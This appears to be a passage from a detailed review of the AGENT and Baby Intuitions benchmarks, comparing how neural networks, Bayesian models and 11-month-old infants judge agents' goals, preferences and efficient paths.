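ToMnet-G's 90% also combines very uneven results. It ordered every type 1.2 pair correctly, but only 57% of type 1.1 pairs. Familiarization is equally informative in both types, but in type 1.2 the right object is also easier to reach. In type 1.1, the agent's earlier choice is the only cue to the right object.

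ToMnet-G had probably learned to predict that agents take the object that is easier to reach, and had learned little about which object a particular agent liked. The average of its two scores, about 79%, is therefore weak evidence that it partly understood preferences. If the scenarios and the four preference types are equal in size, type 1.1 has 30 pairs and ToMnet-G got 17 of them right. Random guessing would get at least 17 right about 29% of the time.

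The network's design may have contributed to this. ToMnet-G produces only one path, so if it can't infer which object the agent prefers, it may predict a path that leads between the two. Small details of the layout would then determine which video gets the higher surprise score. BIPaCK avoids this problem by averaging surprise over many possible preferences.

ToMnet-G got the lowest score, ordering only 5% of type 2.5 pairs correctly when Shu and colleagues left that type out of training. It usually gave a higher surprise score when the agent avoided the wall than when the agent went straight through it. A score this far below chance (50%) suggests that the model's expectation was consistently wrong.

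That expectation may have come from the other efficiency types. In each of them, the agent takes a more direct path at test than it did in familiarization. A network trained on those types can reduce its error by learning that agents straighten their paths, without learning why. This rule fails when the most direct path leads through a wall. A network that expected agents to repeat their earlier paths would fail type 2.5 in the same way, but that expectation would have produced large errors on the other four types during training.

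This may also explain why, in the main results, ToMnet-G scored 71% when a whole scenario was left out of training but only 65% when one type was, even though leaving out a whole scenario should make the test harder. When only one type is missing, the network still trains on the most similar types and can learn a rule that works for them but fails on the missing one. When the whole scenario is missing, it has less opportunity to learn that rule. The gap is only six points, though, and some of it may be chance.

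BIPaCK misjudged unusually small obstacles because it compared the right quantities but used inaccurate values for them. Better estimates of effort could correct those errors, whereas more accurate positions or distances would not have helped ToMnet-G with the wall.

### Judging a path after the screen has gone

The results on unobserved constraints are easy to misread because people and models received different inputs. People saw the agent swerve or jump behind a screen, and then saw what the screen had hidden. The models received the scene with the screen already removed and a fitted curve in place of the hidden part of the path.

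The models therefore used a visible obstacle to judge the path, while the scenario is supposed to test whether they can infer a hidden obstacle from the path. Neither model could express a guess about a wall it could not see, because BIPaCK takes the layout of the scene as given and ToMnet-G outputs only the agent's movements. Their scores show that they could judge whether a path suited an obstacle once it was in view, but are no evidence that either model inferred the obstacle while it was hidden.

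Both kinds of reasoning usually give the same answer, so pairwise accuracy can't distinguish them. The earlier example, with a 4-unit direct route and an 8-unit detour, shows when they agree and when they don't. One observer waits until the screen is gone, then judges how surprising the detour was, given what the screen hid. The other uses the detour to predict what is behind the screen and is surprised if the prediction is wrong.

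| Agent and setting | Observer | Surprise if there is a wall | Surprise if there is no wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient agent (β = 1), wall as likely as not | Judges the path afterwards | 0 | 4.0 |
| | Predicts the scene beforehand | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| Less efficient agent (β = 0.2), wall 10% likely | Judges the path afterwards | 0 | 1.2 |
| | Predicts the scene beforehand | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The figures are in nats, the units of the log-probability score. The two observers are almost indistinguishable when the agent is efficient. When the agent is less efficient and there are few walls, they disagree about which outcome is more surprising. The observer who predicts the scene thinks the agent probably just wandered, so it expects empty floor and finds a wall surprising. The observer who judges the path still finds a detour easier to understand when there is a wall to go around.

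AGENT has no trials of this second kind because its agents always move efficiently. The human ratings don't show how people reached their answers. A person might have imagined an obstacle while the screen was up, or waited until the screen was gone and then judged whether the jump made sense. The videos allow both approaches, but the models' input allowed only the second.

A more direct test would score what a model predicts behind the screen before anything reveals it. AGENT's files include the images needed to test a video-prediction network this way, by measuring its error on the frames that reveal the hidden area. But the training trials contain only expected outcomes, so the screens in them hide obstacles that justify the agent's path. A network could learn that screens hide obstacles and pass type 3.1 without using the jump. Type 3.2 would be a better test, because both of its outcomes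 reveal an obstacle and only one fits the path.

Researchers who use object data instead of images would need to check whether the data reveals hidden obstacles. The data files list the contents of every frame by name, with separate entries for "obstacle" and "occluder" (the screen). If the list for a familiarization video includes the obstacle behind the screen, a model that reads the list doesn't have to infer that the obstacle is there.

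### Use of AGENT since 2021

Giving the models the true position and identity of everything in the scene affects the other scenarios too. It makes the comparison between the two models fairer, because neither could lose points by misperceiving the scene, but it makes the comparison with people less equal, because the participants had only the videos. Anyone repeating the experiments also has to prepare the data in the same way, including details such as the curve that fills in a hidden path.

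In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) wanted to test their network on AGENT but found no code for the benchmark or for either model. They tried to rebuild the method from the published description and found it "an extremely challenging task". They knew of no other paper that had evaluated a model on AGENT, and suspected that the missing code was the reason.

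IBM Research announced in 2021 that the dataset was coming out "along with two machine learning models". The project's public code repository, MicroSTM's *AGENT-synthesis*, contains the program that generates the videos. Its instructions cover the dataset but don't mention the two models, BIPaCK and ToMnet-G. Other researchers can therefore obtain the trials and make new ones, but they have to write their own versions of the models to compare results.

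The clearest later use of AGENT is a 2024 extension by Chen and colleagues, which added agents that can't see everything in the scene. Four of the six people behind it had also worked on AGENT. ToMnet-G made many errors on the new trials, which is further evidence that its score of 90% on the original ones did not reflect a general ability to reason about agents. However, it had only 360 trials of the new kind to train on, less than a fifth as many as before, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the failure.

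Few groups have used AGENT, so its main findings rest on one set of experiments with two models. Nobody outside the original group has published a test of whether a different network would fail type 2.5 in the same way, or whether BIPaCK's advantage depends on how its designers prepared the data. The results for individual trial types are especially uncertain because each comes from a few dozen pairs at most.

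AGENT also leaves out some of what infants appear to understand about agents. Bortoletto and colleagues point out that it has no trials with several agents, with a goal that is out of reach, or in which an agent has to act on one object to get another. Because the same single agent appears in familiarization and at test, a model that learned "agents go for the red object" would score as well on preferences as one that learned "this agent prefers red". Buresh and Woodward separated these possibilities in infants by introducing a second person, and doing the same for models requires a benchmark that can introduce a second agent.

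## The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues released the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) in the same year as AGENT. Its trials can include a second agent, an agent that needs a key, an agent that cannot reach the object it prefers, or an agent that has moved inefficiently from the start. HBToM, the Bayesian model with a built-in planner, scores about 95% or higher on every part. No neural network has done so. Each passes some tasks and scores near chance on others, and two of the best have almost opposite strengths. One ranks an agent's choices correctly but ignores which agent is choosing, while the other tracks which agent is choosing but does not rank the choices correctly.

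### Five tasks on a grid

Each BIB episode has eight familiarization trials and a test trial, all on a 10-by-10 grid seen from above. The agents, objects, keys and locks are all simple shapes, so an observer must identify each one mainly from what happens to it.

The preference task is the one in which a red and a blue object swap places. In the multi-agent task, an agent also picks the same object eight times, but the objects appear all over the grid, so the agent doesn't favour one location. At test, either the same agent or a new one goes to the object the first agent passed over. The model's surprise should be higher when it is the same agent. In the inaccessible-goal task, the agent goes to the less-preferred object in both test videos, but in one of them black barriers enclose the object it prefers.

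The efficiency task has three parts. In path control, the agent first goes around a barrier. The barrier then disappears or moves, and the agent takes either the most efficient route or its old one. Time control compares the most efficient route with an inefficient one that takes just as long. In the irrational-agent part, two agents follow the same curved paths during familiarization, but only one has a barrier to go around. At test, both make a needless detour.

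In the instrumental-action task, a green barrier encloses the object during familiarization. The agent fetches a key and puts it in a lock, the barrier vanishes, and the agent goes to the object. One part of the test removes the barrier, and another puts it where it blocks nothing. In both parts, the agent goes either straight to the object, which is expected, or to the key, which is unexpected. In the blocking-barrier part, the agent goes to the key in both videos, which is expected only when the barrier still encloses the object.

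In four of these tests (multi-agent, inaccessible goal, irrational agent and blocking barrier), the agent does the same thing in both videos and the circumstances differ. In the others, the agent's behaviour differs. A model can pass the four tests with identical behaviour by reacting to the circumstances, even if it cannot predict what the agent will do.

The 28,000 training episodes teach the parts separately:

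- In 10,000 episodes, an agent crosses the grid to a single object.
- In another 10,000, an agent repeatedly chooses one of two objects right beside it.
- In 4,000, a new agent takes over partway through, with only one object present.
- In the last 4,000, a green barrier encloses the agent itself, and it uses a key to get out.

All of the training episodes end in expected outcomes. Gandhi and colleagues also allow models to use other training or built-in knowledge, since infants already have some knowledge when they arrive at the laboratory.

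Every model faces the same split between training and test, whereas AGENT's designers left out different types of trial in turn.

### Scores for six models

Gandhi and colleagues derived their three baselines from ToMnet. Video-RNN predicts the next frame, while BC-RNN and BC-MLP predict the agent's next move, an approach called behaviour cloning. Video-RNN and BC-RNN use a recurrent network, which processes the steps of each trial in order. BC-MLP instead averages randomly sampled moments from familiarization.

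Hein and Diepold replaced the recurrent network with a video transformer, which can compare any moment of an episode directly with any other. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE, the Intuitive Reasoning Network, which takes as input the data files that come with the videos rather than the videos themselves. It turns each frame into a graph, in which every agent, object and piece of barrier is a point with a type, position, colour and shape, and lines between the points represent spatial relations. A transformer summarises the familiarization trials, and the network predicts where the agent will go next.

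| Pairwise accuracy (%) | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: path control | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: time control | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
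| Efficiency: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The neural networks' scores all use the largest error in the test trial. HBToM's use its own measure of plausibility.

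### Places and nearer objects

BC-MLP scored only 26.3% on preferences because it had learned the agent's usual location, which may be partly due to its design. In the preference task, the agent starts from the same place every time and heads for roughly the same spot, so averaging its moves preserves its usual direction. In the multi-agent task, the objects appear all over the grid and the agent has no usual direction. BC-MLP scored 48.7% there, so what it had learned about location neither helped nor hurt.

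The two recurrent networks also scored close to 50% on preferences, but for a different reason. They predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object in about 70% of trials. This shortcut is right about half the time because Gandhi and colleagues arranged the grids so that the preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther. The failure surprised the researchers because both networks had learned the training version of the task, in which an agent picks one of two objects beside it. They suspect that the networks learned to use very short familiarization trials and failed to generalize to the longer ones in the test.

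The baselines scored higher on inaccessible goals, at 74% to 82%, but a model could score about 75% without representing preferences at all. It would only have to treat walls as impassable and predict that every agent will go to the nearest object it can reach. When barriers enclose the preferred object, this model correctly predicts that the agent will go to the other one. When both objects are open, it predicts the wrong object about half the time, and it passes those pairs. In the remaining pairs it predicts both videos correctly, so chance decides which gets the higher surprise score. The video baseline often predicted that the agent would go to the enclosed object, so it did not reliably account even for the walls.

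All the networks did well on path control and time control, which follow most directly from the 10,000 training episodes in which agents cross the grid to an object. But the baselines overgeneralized from those episodes. Their irrational-agent scores show that they mostly predicted efficient movement even from agents that had been wandering for eight trials. They also predicted that agents with a key would go straight for the object. That prediction works when there is no barrier, works less well when a barrier is out of the way, and is nearly useless when the barrier blocks the object. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the training episodes contain few frames of an agent travelling to a key, because the key starts close by.

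The video baseline did somewhat worse when Gandhi and colleagues used agent and object shapes that had not appeared in training. Its score on inaccessible goals fell from 74.0% to 61.7%, while most of its other scores changed less.

### Preferences without agents, and the reverse

Hein and Diepold's video transformer was the first of these networks to do well on preferences, scoring 80.8%. It usually predicted that the agent would follow the preferred object to its new place. Its 49.2% on multi-agent pairs suggests that it predicted the same for any agent, so a newcomer's choice of the other object would be as surprising as the familiar agent's. In 27.9% of cases, the transformer redrew the familiar agent where the newcomer should have been.

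BIB's training episodes do little to teach a network to treat a new agent differently from the old one. Whenever a new agent replaces the old one in training, the grid has one object and both agents go to it, so a network that ignores the change predicts just as well.

Hein and Diepold also found that the transformer did almost as well on the preference task with one familiarization trial as with eight. Pairwise accuracy cannot show whether the extra trials made the model more confident.

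IRENE scored 74.9% on multi-agent pairs and 48.5% on preferences. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can bind preferences to specific agents. This is hard to reconcile with the preference score, since a network can't bind a preference to an agent without knowing which object the agent prefers. One possible explanation is that in the preference task, the object's identity and its old location lead to opposite predictions, so a network that had learned a little of both might score about 50%. In the multi-agent task, location is uninformative, so identity would decide the prediction. Another possibility is that IRENE passes the multi-agent pairs without using preferences.

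### A near-perfect score without efficient paths

Bortoletto and colleagues removed or replaced parts of IRENE to find out what each contributed. The full network receives local relations, which link things in neighbouring squares, and remote relations such as "left of" and "above", which hold at any distance. One version had only the local relations, and another had only the remote ones. A third replaced the transformer with a recurrent network, and a fourth used a simpler method to combine information from each point's neighbours in the graph.

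| Version of IRENE | Multi-agent | Irrational agent | Path control | Preference | Blocking barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 74.9 | 85.7 | 98.1 | 48.5 | 83.5 |
| Local relations only | 98.2 | 99.7 | 31.7 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Remote relations only | 50.0 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 50.7 | 83.8 |
| Recurrent network for familiarization | 49.7 | 52.4 | 97.3 | 48.2 | 83.2 |
| Simpler graph method | 50.3 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 49.7 | 48.0 |

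(The published ablation table gives 79.4 for the full network on multi-agent pairs, probably a misprint for the 74.9 in the main results.)

With only local relations, the graph usually has no edge between the agent and anything else. The network then has little information about where the barriers are relative to the agent, which explains the 31.7% on path control. The 98.2% on multi-agent pairs is harder to explain, because a network that cannot predict an efficient path to an object has probably not inferred where each agent wants to go.

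The way BIB pairs its videos suggests how the network could have passed. According to Hein and Diepold, both videos in a multi-agent pair show an agent going to the less-liked object, and only the agent's identity differs. A network passes if its errors are consistently smaller for newcomers, whatever the reason. The irrational-agent pairs, on which this version scored 99.7%, also show the same behaviour in both videos. Their familiarization paths match too, and the difference is whether a barrier stood in the way. A network could therefore pass by responding to the barrier, without evaluating how efficiently the agent moved. On the five tests where the agent's behaviour differs between the two videos, the same network scored between 32% and 52%.

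The 98.2% therefore most likely reflects sensitivity to a change of agent, not to what either agent wants. A new agent may also affect infants in unintended ways. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) found no reliable difference in how long 11-month-olds looked at the two multi-agent outcomes.

BIB already contains videos that could show whether IRENE simply makes smaller errors for newcomers. In some, either the familiar agent or the newcomer goes to the object that the familiar agent prefers. The newcomer should be slightly more surprising, so a network that simply makes smaller errors for newcomers would fail.

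The multi-agent result is fragile. Each of the other three changes brought it down to chance, while path control stayed above 94%. The version with a recurrent network also failed to separate efficient from inefficient agents, as did the two recurrent baselines. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a point in favour of transformers, but Hein and Diepold's transformer scored only 34.1% on that test, so using a transformer cannot fully explain the success.

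### What the training episodes teach

BIB's design assumes that a model can learn the parts separately and then combine them. To test this, Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four training tasks.

IRENE scored 48.5% on the preference task when trained only on the preference episodes, the same as with full training. None of the other training combinations changed the score by more than two points. Whatever IRENE learned from episodes in which agents chose between two nearby objects did not carry over to agents that had to cross the grid and whose preferred object had moved.

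The multi-agent results are more favourable. Only three combinations of training episodes raised the multi-agent score well above chance, and all three included both the preference episodes and the episodes in which a new agent takes over. A network trained on the new-agent episodes and on long journeys to a single object, but not on choices, stayed at about 50%. If IRENE were only reacting to new agents, it isn't obvious why it would also need training on agents' choices. This is the best evidence that preferences play some part in its 74.9% score. However, adding the key episodes to the preference and new-agent episodes eliminated the gain, although keys have nothing to do with what each agent prefers. A network that had learned to track each agent's preferences should not have lost that ability so easily.

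On the instrumental-action task, IRENE averaged about 87% across the three parts after training only on journeys to a single object, with no keys. That is roughly 16 points higher than after full training, and higher than any neural network's average in the main table. In two of the three parts, the right answer is that the agent goes straight to the object, which is what single-object training teaches. A high average on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what the key is for.

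Bortoletto and colleagues make a related point in IRENE's defence, arguing that it did worse than other networks on those two parts because it relies less on the rule that agents go straight to objects, and that its 83.5% on blocking barriers shows the benefit. The second claim is fair, since no other network in the table passed 65% there. But an observer that understood the barrier would also expect the agent to ignore the key when the barrier is out of the way. IRENE scored 52.4% on those pairs, so at best it had learned part of what a barrier does.

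Leaving out all the key episodes hardly changed IRENE's average over the five tasks, which stayed at about 75%. But its score on inaccessible goals fell by about eight points, and its score on the easier instrumental pairs rose.

### Whether to compare the networks with HBToM

Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their results table, saying that the model makes strong assumptions and uses its own plausibility rating, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned on artificial episodes similar to BIB's test.

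Their objection has some force. Tuning such a rating requires examples of implausible trials, a kind of information that the networks never had.

There are also good reasons to compare them. BIB requires only a ranking, which doesn't depend on the units of surprise. The tuned weights also matter less than they may seem to. HBToM's belief about the goal changes most when a familiar agent switches objects, less when a newcomer chooses, and least when the familiar agent repeats its choice. If the other two measures are equal, any weights that make plausibility fall as surprise rises will rank both the preference pair and the multi-agent pair correctly. HBToM's lead on those tasks probably comes from the programmers' decision to represent each agent's preference separately, not from the tuning.

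The networks' scores also involve some tailoring, since they depend on the choice between maximum and mean error. Scored by the mean, IRENE would get 63.6% on multi-agent pairs instead of 74.9%, and 99.4% on blocking barriers instead of 83.5%. IRENE also reads exact positions from data files, as HBToM does. Li and colleagues mark four of the six models in their comparison as having used such information, most of them neural networks.

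Hein and Diepold, like Li and colleagues, report HBToM's scores beside the networks' and warn readers about what HBToM was given, which seems the better practice. HBToM's scores show that the familiarization trials contain enough information to pass every task, so ambiguous videos don't explain why the networks score 50%. The scores don't show that Bayesian models learn better than networks, because HBToM learned very little.

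### Later results and larger models

As of 2026, the most recent BIB scores appear to be those that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Two members of the group had helped create BIB. The group's transformer predicts pixels and receives only one familiarization trial, chosen at random, with no positions or labels. It scored 73.7% on preferences and 50.2% on multi-agent pairs, similar to Hein and Diepold's model, but its 80.4% on irrational-agent pairs was far higher than theirs.

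On blocking barriers it scored 21.4%, the lowest score of any of these networks on that test. It often predicted that the green barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. Li and colleagues think it had learned how many frames usually pass before the barrier disappears. In the test, the agent has farther to travel, so the prediction comes too early.

The same transformer shows more clearly how one expectation can produce both a near-perfect score and a very low one. Li and colleagues added eight new tasks in BIB's format, including two about beliefs. In one, an agent's goal object moves to another room while the agent watches, and in the other it moves while the agent is away. The agent should search the new room if it saw the move and the old room if it did not. The transformer got 97.5% of the pairs right when the agent had watched and 2.4% when it had not, evidently because it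 expected the agent to go wherever the object was. If the benchmark had included only the first task, the transformer would have seemed to understand what agents know.

All of these networks are small by present standards. Hein and Diepold's video transformer has 772,162 adjustable parameters, and the two behaviour-cloning baselines have just under a million each. The model in *BabyVLM-V2*, which is inspired by infant learning, has 1.1 billion parameters in its "compact" language component and 300 million in its vision component, making it roughly 1,800 times as large as the video transformer.

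Larger models alone may not close the gaps in the table, since several of them come from what the training episodes leave out. But the results cannot support general claims about what AI models fail to infer about agents. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), which presents reasoning tasks based on developmental psychology, reports that most such tasks are trivial for leading models when given as text. However, success on text tasks doesn't show that a model would pass BIB's video tests.

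## Infants and models watching the same videos

BIB's accuracy scores measure how often a model's output matches the designers' labels for which outcome is unexpected. The designers based these labels on earlier experiments in which infants watched hands, puppets and other animations rather than BIB's grids. Stojnić and colleagues, a group that included all four of BIB's designers, later showed some of the benchmark's videos to 11-month-olds. The infants responded as the labels predict on two of the six tasks and showed no reliable difference between outcomes on the other four.

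### Eleven-month-olds on Zoom

The infants watched from home over Zoom while their caretakers kept their own eyes closed. After eight familiarization videos, each infant saw both test outcomes. Each video froze when the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed on the screen until the infant looked away for two seconds or until a minute had passed. The experimenter who timed how long the infants looked did not know which video was playing.

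The first experiment tested 26 infants on the two tasks with the most consistent support in earlier research. One was BIB's preference task, which the researchers call "goal-directed". The other was the efficient-agent task, in which an agent that has gone around a barrier either adapts to a new layout or repeats its old path. Infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in both tasks, but the efficient-agent result is hard to rely on. The published F value of 2.60 would give a p value of about 0.12, whereas the reported p value is 0.016. The 2.60 may be a t value instead. The researchers also did not match the lengths of the test videos until the second experiment, so infants may have looked longer at one path because the agent took longer to travel it.

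The second experiment is better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues preregistered it and tested 58 infants in 288 sessions, and 32 of the infants completed all six tasks.

| Task | Sessions | Infants' looking | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (goal-directed) | 48 | Longer at the unexpected outcome | 0.049 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | No significant difference, but longer at the expected outcome | 0.071 |
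| Inaccessible goal | 47 | No significant difference | 0.891 |
| Efficient agent | 47 | Longer at the unexpected outcome | 0.008 |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | No significant difference | 0.119 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | No significant difference | 0.853 |

Across all six tasks combined, infants did not look significantly longer at the unexpected outcomes (p = 0.133). A strict correction for six tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The efficient-agent result would barely meet that threshold, and the preference result would not. The preference result is still credible because the first experiment produced the same result (p = 0.040), as have many repetitions of Woodward's study.

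Even on these two tasks, if the differences in looking time are roughly normally distributed, the F values imply that only about 61% of infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in the preference task and about 66% in the efficient-agent task. Looking time is a noisy measure, so a single infant's looks are a poor guide to what that infant expects. A network with the same pairwise accuracies, by contrast, would seem to have learned little.

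### Why four tasks showed no difference

Small samples are only part of the explanation. *15‐Month‐Olds' Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts* (Yasuda, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two of these tasks to estimate that 32 infants would give an 81% chance of detecting a difference. Each task here had at least 47 infants, so it would probably have detected an effect of similar size but could have missed a weaker one.

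Stojnić and colleagues offer a different explanation for each task, and most can be tested. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appears only in the outcome labelled "expected", and infants may have looked at it simply because it was new. Buresh and Woodward avoided this problem by showing the new person in both test events. Doing the same with BIB's shapes would show whether novelty hid infants' expectation about the familiar agent.

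In the inaccessible-goal task, infants may have been surprised to see barriers enclose an object, whatever the agent did next. Or they may have taken the rearranged grid for a new place and not assumed that the agent's preference still applied there. If the second explanation is right, infants should no longer succeed on the preference task when its barriers move between familiarization and test. This explanation could also account for the multi-agent result, since the barriers moved in that task too.

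The researchers suggest that infants did not understand what the key does in the instrumental-action task. In earlier studies, infants succeeded with familiar actions, such as pulling a cloth to get a toy, or with new tools they had first handled themselves. The researchers propose making the key or the objects change colour on contact, since such changes have helped young infants see that an unfamiliar action has an effect. Age may also matter, since only some of the 10-month-olds in Sommerville and Woodward's cloth study understood what the pull was for.

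The inefficient-agent result is the hardest to interpret. Infants saw an agent take detours, then saw it take either an efficient route or another detour. Some earlier studies found that infants expect nothing in particular from such an agent, but another found that they expect it to become efficient if a new obstacle appears. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the changes in their grids prompted this expectation of efficiency weakly, or in only some infants. Changing one feature of the grids at a time would test this, but the existing data fit either account.

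They nevertheless conclude that infants expect efficiency even from agents that were inefficient before. Their evidence is that infants' responses to the efficient and inefficient agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.484). But a nonsignificant difference does not show that the responses were the same, and infants did not reliably attend longer to the inefficient agent's detour than to its efficient route. This experiment therefore gives little support to the conclusion, though it may be right.

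### Older infants and imitation

The later study by Yasuda and colleagues used similar grids with 15-month-olds and handles a null result better. One shape repeatedly copied a second shape's movement but not a third's, then approached one of the two at test. The 33 infants looked longer when it approached the shape it had not copied (p = 0.001).

In another version, the same copied movement also took the shape around a barrier to an object that changed colour when touched. The 32 infants who saw this version showed no significant difference at test (p = 0.713). Responses to the two versions differed when compared directly (p = 0.038). The comparison of efficient and inefficient agents lacks this kind of evidence.

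The colour change might have distracted the infants, so the researchers added one to the first version and tested 32 more infants. They still looked longer when the shape approached the one it had not copied (p = 0.006). This result calls for caution because the researchers excluded another 29 sessions, almost half of the total, mostly for technical problems, caretaker interference or failure to finish.

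Yasuda and colleagues give two possible reasons for the null result. Infants may have decided the shape was moving to reach the object, not to be sociable, or they may be unable to see imitation as social when an object is involved. The study tested no models, and its results can't be used to directly check the labels in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where the approach comes first and the imitation second.

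### Comparing the networks with the infants

Stojnić and colleagues compared the infants with BIB's three baseline networks: BC-MLP, BC-RNN and the video model. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and used its maximum error as the measure of surprise.

Seconds of looking and prediction errors have different units, so the researchers standardized both within each task, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardized score of zero for the unexpected outcome means that the observer found the two outcomes equally surprising on average, and a positive score means that the unexpected one was more surprising. The distance between a network and the infants is then

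error = √[ (1/6) × Σ (m − h)² ]

where m is the network's average score for the unexpected outcome in a task, h is the infants' average, and the sum runs over the six tasks. The video model's error was 0.297, BC-RNN's was 0.319 and BC-MLP's was 0.492. The researchers also included an imaginary baseline that is never surprised, with a score of zero on every task. Its error was only 0.143, so it was closer to the infants than any of the networks.

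This is less bad for the networks than it sounds, because a network can match the infants on which outcome is surprising and still do worse than the baseline. When m is zero, the formula gives the typical size of the infants' responses, which is small because looking times vary so much. To beat the baseline on a task, a network's response has to be in the same direction as the infants' and less than twice as strong. For example, if the infants' average were 0.15 and a network's were 0.60, the network would be three times as far from the infants as the baseline is.

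In the efficient-agent task, all three networks expected efficient movement, as infants did, but more strongly, and the formula can count that extra strength as error. A model that gave every unexpected video the same high score and every expected video the same low score would average 1 on each task. It would rank every pair as the designers intended, yet its error would be at least 0.86, much higher than that of any of the three networks.

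The errors therefore support the claim that the networks' responses differ from infants' in size and pattern, but they do not show that the networks know less about agents. Stojnić and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and its results depend on the four tasks where the infants' averages may be mostly noise.

Infants clearly differed from these networks on the preference task, which tests a question central to goal inference. Infants expected the agent to go to the same object as before, while BC-MLP predicted that it would go to the same place. The other two networks' predictions did not clearly favor either.

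Stojnić and colleagues report another difference on the inefficient-agent task, where the networks did not expect the agent to become efficient. That result is hard to reconcile with the video model's score of 50.1% on BIB's own irrational-agent pairs, which suggests that it expected similar behavior from efficient and inefficient agents. Given the doubts about what the infants expected, this task is weak evidence of a difference between infants and networks.

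### "Babies beat AI"

*Infants Outperform AI in "Commonsense Psychology"*, a news item from the Association of American Universities, reported that infants are better than AI at detecting what motivates people's actions. The Daily Beast's *Babies Still Beat AI Bots at This Critical Intelligence Benchmark* said its writers would like to see ChatGPT try the task, and presented the result as reassurance about an AI takeover.

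The experiment tested three small networks that had learned about agents only from BIB's training videos, whereas the infants had 11 months' experience of real people. It did not test large language models such as ChatGPT, or HBToM, which had already done well on every BIB task in 2022 with the help of built-in knowledge.

The Daily Beast also wrote that infants stared longer when the shapes did something unexpected, but they did so reliably on only two of the six tasks. Judged only by the designers' labels, the video model would match or beat the infants' total. It succeeded on the efficient-agent task, seemed to succeed on inaccessible goals, and passed some of the instrumental-action trials.

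Stojnić and colleagues argue that the last two successes do not reflect an understanding of goals. The video model could have passed the inaccessible-goal task by using a shortcut, and the networks passed the instrumental trials only when the green barrier was absent. These are good reasons for doubt, but the researchers are more generous to the infants, whose failures they attribute to features of the videos, while they attribute the networks' successes to shortcuts. Decades of other experiments justify some of this generosity, but they are separate evidence from the study that made headlines.

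### Two networks that both resemble infants

The clearest difference between infants and the three baseline networks was that infants expected agents to pursue objects and the networks did not. This difference does not hold for neural networks in general. Hein and Diepold's later video transformer usually expects the agent to go to the preferred object in its new place, as infants do.

Hein and Diepold's transformer ranked only 29.5% of BIB's irrational-agent pairs correctly. They say this failure is more in line with infants, who seemed to expect both efficient and inefficient agents to act efficiently.

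Bortoletto and colleagues make a similar claim for their network, IRENE, based on the opposite result. IRENE's ranking matched the benchmark's on 85.7% of the irrational-agent pairs, and they report that its standardized score comes closest to the infants' on this task.

Both claims are possible because the infants' average on this task is small and uncertain. The infants also saw different pairs, in which a single inefficient agent took either an efficient route or a detour, so they never compared detours by two different agents. If infants expect the same of both agents, their equivalent score on BIB's pairs would be around 50%. The transformer does resemble the infants in having nearly equal average surprise at the two agents.

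Bortoletto and colleagues add that IRENE also generally agrees with infants on the inaccessible-goal, efficient-agent and instrumental-action tasks. Of these three tasks, infants had a reliable expectation only in the efficient-agent task. On the inaccessible-goal task, IRENE ranks 85.8% of pairs correctly, while the infants looked almost equally long at both outcomes.

The transformer scored about as high on inaccessible goals, but its predictions were less certain than that accuracy suggests. Hein and Diepold measured their entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more widely over the agent's possible positions in the last frame. Entropy averaged 1.10 when the preferred object was enclosed and 1.47 when both objects were open, compared with 0.58 for training videos with a single object. Its predictions were uncertain in both cases, though less so when the agent could reach only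 one object.

### Choosing a human standard

A model's surprise scores can be compared with the designers' labels, infants' looking times or adults' ratings, and it may do well by one standard and badly by another. In this study, infants' looking times reliably matched BIB's labels on only two tasks. Adults' average ratings matched AGENT's labels on every pair, but those adults watched different videos, so their ratings can't resolve the disagreement between BIB's labels and the infants' looking times.

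Infant data are the right standard for claims about development, such as the claim that a network trained on a child's experience comes to expect what a child expects. They are a poor standard for whether a model infers goals and constraints, because wherever infants show no difference, a model can match them by having no expectation at all. A model that had learned nothing about keys would match the 11-month-olds better than one that understood what the key does, and a network that guessed on the multi-agent task would match infants better than one that tracked each agent's preferences.

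For goal inference, the labels are more useful, provided there is a good argument for each one. When an agent ignores its preferred object because barriers enclose that object, the label follows from what barriers do and remains sensible whether or not 11-month-olds respond to the scene. The label for a previously inefficient agent is less secure because it depends on whether an observer should treat the agent's wandering as a lasting trait or as something that might change in a new setting. Adults' ratings would help most in cases like this. They can also measure how much more surprising people find one outcome than the other.

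## Tests of large pretrained models

Large pretrained models have learned from far more data than the three networks that Stojnić and colleagues compared with infants, in some cases from over a million hours of video or much of the text on the Web. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured such a model's surprise on AGENT, BIB or a similar set of agent videos. In the closest experiment, vision-language models chose between two possible outcomes, and the best model chose much as adults do. Surprise tests of pretrained models have mostly tested physics, and models have scored much lower on harder benchmarks than on the first ones.

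### Woodward's task as a choice between two pictures

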